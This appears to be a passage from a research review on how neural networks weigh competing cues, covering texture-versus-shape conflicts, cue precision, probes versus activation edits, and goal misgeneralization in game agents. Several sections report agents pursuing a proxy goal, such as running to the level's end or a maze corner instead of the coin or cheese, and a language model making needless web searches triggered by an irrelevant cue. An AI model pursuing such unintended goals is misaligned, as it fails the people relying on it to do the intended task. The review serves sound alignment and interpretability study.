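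Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet picture with a constant value. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while ResNet-50 networks trained from the start on the altered pictures reached 63.5%. About five-sixths of the drop therefore came from unfamiliarity with the altered pictures rather than from missing information.

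Retraining, though, shows what a new network could learn from the remaining information, not how much the original relied on the missing cue. In the two-cue model, a network with w_s = 0 depends entirely on texture, but a new network trained without texture would learn to use shape and might be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different network from the original, and that removing one of several redundant inputs can fail to reveal its importance. Without retraining, a drop in accuracy after suppressing a cue could come from the network's reliance on that cue, the unfamiliarity of the altered inputs, or both.

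An alteration meant to remove information can itself act as a rival cue. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs. A ResNet-50 then labeled a flatworm "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", depending on which patches were missing. The black squares resembled something the network had learned to recognize, so they competed with the worm as a cue. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, most of the network's labels were largely unrelated to the original object.

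Vision transformers were much less affected, but Jain and colleagues could remove patches from a transformer's input instead of painting them black. They couldn't do this with a convolutional network, which needs a complete picture. Training a ResNet on pictures with missing patches also reduced the problem. Some differences between architectures when a cue is suppressed may therefore reflect how they respond to damaged pictures rather than which cues they use.

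Unfamiliar images affect suppression tests and shape bias scores differently. If a network answers "jigsaw puzzle" because a picture looks strange, a suppression test counts the error as reliance on the missing cue, which can overstate that reliance. The shape bias score excludes that answer.

Neither test shows the network making an ordinary decision, but a suppression test can include a control picture that looks as strange as the one without the cue but still contains it. The photographs with grid lines were close to such a control. On the 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines and 7% after the shuffle. The difference of 47 percentage points is a better estimate of how much losing the arrangement reduces accuracy than the full loss of 93 points.

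## How does the way cues are paired in training change the response to conflict?

The more reliably a cue predicts the correct answer in training, the more often the trained network follows that cue in a conflict. Training on randomly repainted photographs was an extreme case because it made texture almost useless as a cue. Park and colleagues studied less extreme cases by controlling how reliably texture predicted the correct answer.

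They gave each training image a texture that belonged to the correct class with probability p and otherwise to some other class. This p is the texture's cue precision. With K classes, the information that the texture carries about the label, in bits, is

I = log₂ K + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p) / (K − 1))

The information is zero at p = 1/K, where the textures match the labels only by chance. At p = 1 it reaches log₂ K, or 3.32 bits for ten classes.

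Precision also determines how much weight a classifier should give texture. By Bayes' rule, seeing the texture of one class multiplies the odds of that class against any other by p(K − 1)/(1 − p). With ten classes, this factor is 1 at p = 0.10, 9 at p = 0.50 and 27 at p = 0.75. At p = 1 it is infinite, so a classifier with any uncertainty about the object's shape does best on the training data by always following texture.

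One experiment used handwritten digits with textured strokes. All results are percentages.

| Precision p | Odds factor | Information (bits) | Matched: correct | Conflict: correct digit | Conflict: texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.13 | 76.6 | 56.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.74 | 86.1 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.75 | 27 | 1.72 | 91.2 | 38.3 | 31.3 |
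| 1.00 | infinite | 3.32 | 98.7 | 0.5 | 97.5 |

The rate at which the classifiers name the digit in a conflict collapses between 0.75 and 1, when the last conflict images are removed from the training data. When a quarter of the training images still had the wrong texture, the classifiers named the digit more often than the texture. Matched accuracy rose as this rate fell, so a developer who picked the classifier with the highest matched accuracy would pick the one that almost never names the right digit in a conflict.

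Park and colleagues say the matched test keeps the training correlation, which would make half of its images conflict images at p = 0.50. But a model with 50.5% accuracy on conflict images could score at most about 75% on such a mixture, and the reported score is 86.1%. The digit and the texture therefore probably agreed on nearly all the matched images.

### New classifiers on frozen networks

The digit results come from probes, simple classifiers that the researchers trained on ten fixed sets of image features: raw pixels, the activations of two untrained networks, and those of seven pretrained networks. Only the probes learned from the textured digits, so the results show how the pairing of cues affects a new final layer, but not how the networks underneath came to represent shape or texture.

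A second set of probes classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a semi-transparent texture laid over each one. The table shows percentages averaged over seven sets of features.

| Precision p | Conflict: correct object | Conflict: texture answers | Texture removed: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56.9 | 4.9 | 65.9 |
| 0.25 | 55.2 | 9.9 | 66.1 |
| 0.50 | 50.8 | 18.3 | 65.7 |
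| 0.75 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 62.7 |
| 1.00 | 11.4 | 85.5 | 35.6 |

As p increased, the probes' preference for texture rose well before their reliance on it did. Between p = 0.10 and p = 0.75, texture answers rose sixfold, but accuracy without the texture fell by only about three percentage points. Even the probes trained at p = 1 recognized about a third of the objects without the texture, three times as many as when the cues conflicted.

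The strength of the texture also mattered, but the three precision levels kept the same order at every strength. At p = 1, texture answers ranged from 60.3% with the faintest overlay to 90.3% with the strongest.

Degrading the training images did not help a probe name the object in conflict images if texture still predicted the label. A probe on a vision transformer with p = 0.50 and another trained on degraded images with p = 1 had similar matched accuracy (89.4% and 89.1%). On conflict images, the first named the object 72.5% of the time and the second 3.7%. The infant-like training schedule discussed earlier also degraded its images but raised shape bias. Its filters may have removed much of the texture, while the degraded images here left it readable.

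Because the features stayed the same, one pretrained network can appear to follow objects or textures depending on how its last layer was trained. A final component can also get its preference from the features it receives. Ritter and colleagues trained a second network, which learns new categories from single examples, on the frozen features of their Inception networks. Its preference for shape over color closely matched that of the Inception network supplying the features and stayed constant throughout training. That training used ordinary photographs and did not pair shape or color with the labels in any new way, which may explain why the result differs from that of the probes.

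### When the network itself learns from the pairing

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on the CIFAR-10 images. They varied the precision of texture in the first stage, then fine-tuned every network on images whose texture strongly predicted the label. Each table cell gives the percentage of object answers on conflict images, followed by the percentage of texture answers. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

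| First-stage precision | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30.5 / 6.8 | 4.7 / 82.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.50 | 15.4 / 55.8 | 0.6 / 98.1 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.75 | 8.8 / 74.7 | 0.2 / 99.4 | 0 / 100 |
| 1.00 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

One epoch of fine-tuning nearly erased the effect of the first stage. But even the best of these networks named only 30.5% of the objects before fine-tuning, where chance is 10%, so they had little object knowledge that could compete with texture.

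The effect of early training lasted longer with the digits, which are easier to recognize. After one epoch of similar fine-tuning, a small convolutional network still named the digit in 63.3% of conflict cases if its first-stage precision had been 0.25, and in 12.5% if it had been 0.75. A small attention-based network named the digit in 95.4% of cases after a first stage at 0.25, and in 48.0% after one at 1.00. How quickly new training overwrites an earlier preference therefore depends on the task and the network.

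### A few levels with the coin somewhere else

A small share of conflicting examples in training can change which cue a game agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents and varied the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. With just 2% of such levels, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, even though the end of the level was still an almost perfect guide to the coin's location in training. Larger shares reduced the problem further. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 networks mostly followed texture when its precision was only 0.75, so no single level of precision separates safe training data from unsafe data.

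Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and it then collected coins placed anywhere. They also took an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level and tested it with the coin made invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, it earned nearly the same reward as with a visible coin, which is strong evidence that it collected coins by accident.

Small displacements worked less well in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region from size 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. When the cheese is near the corner, an agent that heads for the corner first and then looks for the cheese may do almost as well as one that goes straight to the cheese.

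Training can also leave out situations where two goals conflict. In another game from the study by Shah and colleagues, apples earn reward and shields protect the agent from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was usually sensible. When tested in 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

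### Searching for the levels where the wrong goal is costly

Training discourages a wrong goal more strongly when following that goal fails more often and loses more reward each time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this idea to explain and reduce goal misgeneralization. Suppose the return (the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less) lies between 0 and 1 in every level, and the intended goal conflicts with an easier one in a share α of the training levels. If an agent follows the easier goal perfectly, its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.001, training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average return may never correct this behavior.

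The alternative is to judge an agent by its regret:

regret in a level = best possible return in that level − the agent's return

An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the usual corner, but high regret when it is elsewhere. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then on any mixture of levels its average return is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, the adversary can choose conflict levels, and the reward is correct in those levels.

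The practical methods only approximate this adversary. One keeps a store of 4,096 levels and replays those with the highest estimated regret. A more flexible one also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones, such as adding a wall. Both need an estimate of the best possible return. The researchers used either the highest return seen so far in that level or an exact solution, which is available only because the games are simple.

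They varied the share of conflict levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% to avoid goal misgeneralization, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. When the competing cue was a dish, ordinary training needed about 1%. The flexible adversary with exact solutions was robust in all three games, even at 0.001%.

The methods worked by raising the share of conflict levels in training, so they failed when the adversary could not find such levels. When there were none, the flexible adversary succeeded only if it could create them by changing levels, for example by moving the cheese.

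Poor estimates of regret were a separate problem. In the game with keys and chests, ordinary training did better than the flexible adversary when the adversary used the highest return seen so far as its estimate of the best possible return. The conflict levels had few chests, so agents rarely achieved a high return there by chance, and the estimates of both the best possible return and the regret were too low.

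An average score on conflict levels can also hide failures in particular places. The researchers kept one maze fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. More conflict levels or better methods generally let the agent reach the cheese in more positions, but some agents still failed to reach it in certain positions.

### The same pairing with a different result

The response depended on how the input represented the cues as well as on the share of conflict levels. In the game with the dish, the agent's input was a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The main experiments marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six identical ones. When the researchers marked the dish only once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with very few conflict levels. Repeating the dish's position added no new information, but it made ordinary training much more likely to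 produce agents that followed the dish. This agrees with the finding by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues that networks favor cues that are easy to extract.

A cue may also have little effect until the agent has learned the behavior that goes with it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning to answer factual questions, where web search helps, and math questions, where running Python code helps. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as an instruction to put the answer between certain tags. They then added the same cue to math questions and measured how much more often the model searched the web.

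| Training examples with the cue that went with search | Increase in searches on math questions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

Each row comes from one training run of only 30 steps, so the drop between 80% and 70% is weak evidence of a threshold. A model trained without any cue showed an increase of 1.5 points, so the last three rows are probably noise.

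When Yang and colleagues attached code-related cues to the math questions instead, the model did not learn to run Python in response to them, although the pairing was just as consistent. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on math hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the model associated a cue with a tool only after learning to use the tool well. They ruled out the simplest alternative, that code-related cues were too weak, by attaching search-related cues to the math questions, which had no effect either. But the study covered only one model and two tasks, so other differences between search and Python could still be responsible.

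An unnecessary search doesn't always make the answer worse, so a test that checks only final answers can miss this behavior. When the researchers penalized unnecessary tool calls during training, the effect of the cue almost disappeared.

### Testing saved checkpoints

A conflict test measures a network's behavior only at the time of testing. After 48 epochs of fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 networks gave texture answers to every conflict image, whatever the precision of texture in their first stage. Some of them had earlier named objects far more often than textures, but detecting this requires testing checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

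Shah and colleagues followed such a change in an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. Early in training, chopping more was always better because the agent was still bad at it. As it improved, it kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left, and most of its environments lost all their trees. Much later, it learned to wait until at least seven trees were standing before chopping. Testing the agent only at the end of training would have revealed only this sustainable policy.

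Preferences can also change in ways that ordinary accuracy doesn't show. The 15 Inception networks that Ritter and colleagues trained had nearly identical accuracy throughout training. Their average preference for shape over color rose from 0.45 at the start to 0.63 at the end, with most of the rise very early. Within a single network, the preference fluctuated by up to three standard deviations, so the result depended on the checkpoint.

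Longer training sometimes removes a misgeneralized goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in the dish game from 200 million to 1,500 million steps and tested the agents every 100 million. When conflict levels made up 0.1% of training, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. The extra training helped much less when the share was smaller.

Researchers also need to test the network before the training under study, because it may already favor a cue. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model that rates image quality, with irrelevant cues that were either correlated with the correct score or independent of it. The model's ratings already shifted in response to cues before this training. Independent pairing reduced the shifts to less than 0.01, while correlated pairing increased them to more than 1.3. Without the measurement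 before training, the researchers could not have known that independent pairing removed an existing sensitivity and correlated pairing strengthened it.

Checkpoints have to be close enough together to show the change. *Shape or Texture* (2021) examined 18 checkpoints of a ResNet-50 over 90 epochs, about one every five epochs. The share of the network's internal features that encoded texture fell during training and the share that encoded shape rose, more quickly when the training images were style-transferred. That spacing is enough to show a gradual trend, but it is too wide to track a change like the CIFAR-10 networks' switch to texture, which happened within a single epoch.

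Even conflict tests at closely spaced checkpoints show only when a preference changed. A cue that loses every conflict at a checkpoint may still be helping the network learn, just as it can still support ordinary recognition. To test whether the network needs the cue at that stage, an experimenter could continue training two copies of the checkpoint, one as before and one with the cue randomly paired with the labels, and compare how fast they improve on images without the cue.

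## Is the losing cue still represented inside the network?

Networks that classify images by texture usually still encode a good deal of information about shape. The maze agent that sometimes runs to the corner also has internal signals that mark the position of the cheese. Testing whether a network uses such information requires a different kind of experiment.

### Reading activations and changing them

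Researchers often measure decodability with a linear probe. If h is the list of activations in one layer of a frozen network, the probe computes

prediction = g(W·h + b)

where W and b are numbers fitted to labeled examples, and g turns the result into class probabilities. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the information is available, not that the rest of the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation reads.

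To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and let the network finish its calculation. The two-cue model illustrates the difference if we give it a hidden layer. Suppose one unit holds the shape cue (h_s = s), another holds the texture cue (h_t = t), and the output is

evidence = w_s·h_s + w_t·h_t

A probe can read s perfectly from h_s whatever the value of w_s, so it doesn't measure the cue's weight. Changing h_s from +1 to −1 does measure it, because the change lowers the evidence by 2·w_s and has no effect if w_s is zero.

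Editing a losing cue may leave the answer unchanged even if the network uses that cue. With weights of 0.3 on shape and 0.5 on texture, a cat's shape with an elephant's texture gives evidence of −0.2, so the answer is "elephant". Reversing the shape signal h_s lowers the evidence to −0.8, but the answer stays "elephant". Researchers can detect the effect only if they record the scores as well as the top answer.

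Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both methods to a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes. The network keeps a list of activations for each patch of the image, plus a summary list that determines its answer. They made the edits with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one image into a run on another.

In the last layers, a probe could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activations of a patch containing an object, but replacing those activations didn't change the network's answer. Probes were much less accurate in the middle layers. But copying one patch's activations in those layers from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two, even though the patch showed the same object in both images. Huang and Chang suggest that the network was still gathering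 the count from the patches in the middle layers and had finished by the last layers. Probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the network uses the information in a patch.

### Two cues that always agree

The clearest evidence that training can weaken a network's representation of a useful cue comes from Hermann and Lampinen, who made images that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colors. In their main comparison, two of these features predicted the label perfectly, and the third was irrelevant. They fitted their probes on images where the features varied independently, because a probe for shape could otherwise have succeeded by using color.

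When two features both predicted the label, one was always much more decodable than the other after training. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, color was more decodable than shape, and shape was more decodable than texture. When color and shape both predicted the label, shape became less decodable than in an untrained network, both in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and in the layer after it. Texture also fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer when it was paired with shape.

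The order of the features was the same before training. Untrained networks are a useful baseline because even random filters preserve much of the information in an image, so a probe can do far better than chance when the network has learned nothing about the cue. In another test, which used large letters made of small letters, probes on an untrained AlexNet identified the large letters and the small letters each with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%.

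Shape has an advantage over texture in these synthetic images, but standard classifiers show the reverse on the Geirhos images. The order probably depends on how easy the particular shapes and textures are to extract, so it doesn't establish a general ranking of the cues.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits that contained an easy feature and a hard one. A single layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required the network to check whether two digits differed. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the hard feature.

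Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label. They could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful probes did little better. Successful decoding may therefore be a better sign that a network uses a feature when it has to construct that feature than when the feature is almost directly available in the input.

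### Shape inside texture-following classifiers

Hermann and colleagues looked for shape information in two ImageNet classifiers they trained on center crops. They fitted probes to predict either the shape or the texture category of the Geirhos images. The table compares the networks' classifications with the accuracy of probes at the end of the convolutional layers. All figures are percentages, and chance for the probes is 6.25%.

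| Network | Shape answers | Shape probe | Texture answers | Texture probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3 | 77.9 | 32.1 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3 | 66.2 | 41.1 | 80.9 |

ResNet-50 classified about one image in six by shape, but a probe could identify the shape in two out of three. This comparison exaggerates how much information the network left unused, because the probes were trained on conflict images and chose among only 16 categories, while the network was trained on ordinary photographs and chose among 1,000 labels. But these differences affect both cues, so they don't easily explain why AlexNet gave more texture answers than shape answers even though shape was easier to decode.

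The shape probes became less accurate in AlexNet's later layers and after ResNet-50's final pooling step, which averages activations across the image. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification stages remove shape information.

*Shape or Texture* estimates how many units in ResNet-50's final layer encode each cue. The researchers gave each photograph several textures. A unit's activations should be correlated between two versions of the same photograph if it encodes shape, and between different photographs with the same texture if it encodes texture. Using these correlations, they attributed 349 of the 2,048 units to shape and 692 to texture. After training on style-transferred images, the figures were 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

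These are estimated shares, not counts of specialized units. The same method attributed 276 units to shape in a BagNet that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. Much of the 349 may therefore reflect small edges or the way the method divides the units.

The researchers also trained a small module on the frozen activations to mark which pixels belonged to an object. A second version also predicted the object's category at each pixel. The score is the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the area of their union, averaged over classes and expressed as a percentage.

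| ResNet-50 | Object region | Region and category |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained for this task | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The ImageNet network's activations were almost as useful for finding the object as those of a network trained for the task. This doesn't prove that they encode the object's outline independently of texture, because the module could find a dog by marking every patch that looks like fur. On style-transferred images, the ImageNet network's scores fell to 45.7 for finding the object's region and 8.5 when the category also had to be correct. The network trained on style-transferred images scored 60.3 and 26.4.

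These results are compatible with those of Hermann and Lampinen, because shape can be decoded far more accurately than chance and still less accurately than before training. The training tasks also differed. In the synthetic images, color alone was enough to determine every answer, so the network did not need shape. In ordinary photographs, many objects have similar textures or colors, so keeping several cues is more useful.

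A cue can also have a stronger internal signal without having more influence on the network's output. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that simple features dominated a network's activations even when it had learned to compute more complex features equally well. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), warns that common analyses can therefore highlight only some of the features a network uses. So texture's larger share of ResNet-50's units doesn't show that texture has twice as much influence as shape.

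### Channels that track the cheese

When a maze agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese, its network may not represent the cheese, or may represent it but give it too little weight. Mini and colleagues looked for signs of the cheese in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out as a map of the picture. They inspected the channels visually and found eleven with high activations at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it.

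To test whether these channels affected the agent's choices, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most probable action changed at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

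The 11% controls for disruption and for anything else the channels encode, so the difference of 29 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of the cheese's position. This difference could still understate how much the agent uses the channels, because two cheese positions often call for the same action.

The effect was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with cheese in a random place and by 0.88% with cheese in the same place. For eleven other random channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The averages are probably small because most squares offer no real choice between the cheese and the corner.

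Mini and colleagues also set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value, as if the cheese were at the corresponding position. The agent often went toward that part of the maze, though less reliably when it was far from the usual route to the corner. They measured the effect by calculating the average probability of each step along the direct route to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

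Another edit used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go toward the cheese, and it often acted as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make it more likely to go toward the cheese. A similar edit for the corner worked only when the researchers added the difference rather than subtracting it.

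After the single-activation edit, the agent sometimes ignored the marked location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese in conflict tests. In those cases, the signal was present in the edited channel, but its effect on the later layers was too weak to steer the agent there. A run to the corner is therefore poor evidence that the agent failed to register the cheese. Repeating the swap only in mazes where the agent normally goes to the corner would test this more directly, since the 40% figure also includes mazes where it normally goes to the cheese.

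*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies similar edits to an agent's plans. The researchers added the internal signal for "never" to squares along a short route, and a signal for a direction of movement to a square on a longer route. In their examples, the agent's internal plan changed after these edits.

### Separating content from style

A network may represent a cue across many units that also respond to other cues. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for combinations of units that separate two kinds of information. They rendered 800 photographs in 800 painting styles and trained a linear transformation to divide a network's activations into three subspaces, one for content (the object and layout), one for style (color and texture), and one for everything else.

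The researchers tested the result on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, they found the 99 images with the most similar activations in each subspace. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, same-style images were about 16 times as common among these neighbors in the style subspace as in the content subspace. Same-scene images were about five times as common in the content subspace as in the style subspace. When the researchers could only assign whole units to one subspace or another, both ratios were close to 1, so individual units did not separate style from content.

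A flexible transformation might create a separation that the network doesn't have. To check this, Saha and colleagues trained the transformation with randomly shuffled content and style labels, and both ratios again stayed close to 1.

On the Geirhos conflict images, the content subspace mainly grouped images by shape and the style subspace by texture. But texture matches were common in both subspaces, partly because matching one of 16 broad texture categories is easy. The separation also largely failed in ResNets, with ratios of about 1.2 for ResNet-50. The method therefore provides little information about the networks used to gather much of the evidence for texture preference.

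For image classifiers, Saha and colleagues measured only how images group together, without testing whether removing the content subspace hurt object recognition. They ran a removal test like this on ten small networks that received noisy motion and color signals and an instruction about which to report. The table shows average accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50%.

| Subspace removed | Reporting motion | Reporting color |
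|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 87 |
| Motion | 51 | 84 |
| Color | 85 | 56 |
| Everything else | 72 | 72 |

Removing the motion subspace almost eliminated the network's ability to report motion but barely affected its ability to report color, and removing the color subspace had nearly the opposite effect. This is much stronger evidence than similarity between images that the network uses the two subspaces separately.

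### Unused directions and unnatural edits

The same small networks also show how a probe can mislead. A single direction in their activations (one weighted combination of units) predicted the strength of the motion signal with an R² of 0.77. But removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percent, so the networks did not need it.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary regression probes on a small transformer. The probes decoded their target, but editing activations along the directions they found did not have the expected effect on the network. This happened even with exhaustive data, so a shortage of examples wasn't the cause. The researchers recommend penalizing large probe weights and choosing the size of the penalty by how well the edits work.

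According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), an edit that removes a cue from the activations has to remove all the information about that cue and leave unrelated information intact. If a copy remains elsewhere, a cue that the network uses can appear irrelevant. An unused cue can appear important if the edit damages other information, as can also happen when researchers shuffle or blur an image.

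Editing a network's activations can leave its behavior unchanged even if the network uses the edited information. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model on text mazes and found that probes could read information about the maze from its activations. But when they replaced the activations, one layer at a time, with those from a maze in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else, the predicted action didn't change in any of 456 runs. They suggest that the information was spread across layers, so the unedited layers may have preserved the original position. Recording only the predicted action would also miss smaller changes in its probability.

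Edits can also produce activations that no ordinary input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with a wide range of methods. Some of these activations are harmless, but others can trigger computations that are normally inactive, which makes it look as if the network relies on a mechanism it doesn't ordinarily use. Cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, raise the same problem, because a network's response to an unusual input may not reflect how it processes ordinary ones.

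In the maze experiments, Mini and colleagues chose the size of the single-activation edit by trying several values in one maze. The swaps used activation values from real mazes, but the combination could still be unnatural, because eleven channels could mark the cheese in one place while the rest of the network marked it in another. Comparing later-layer activations after the swap with those from a maze where the cheese really is in the new place would show how unnatural the combination is.
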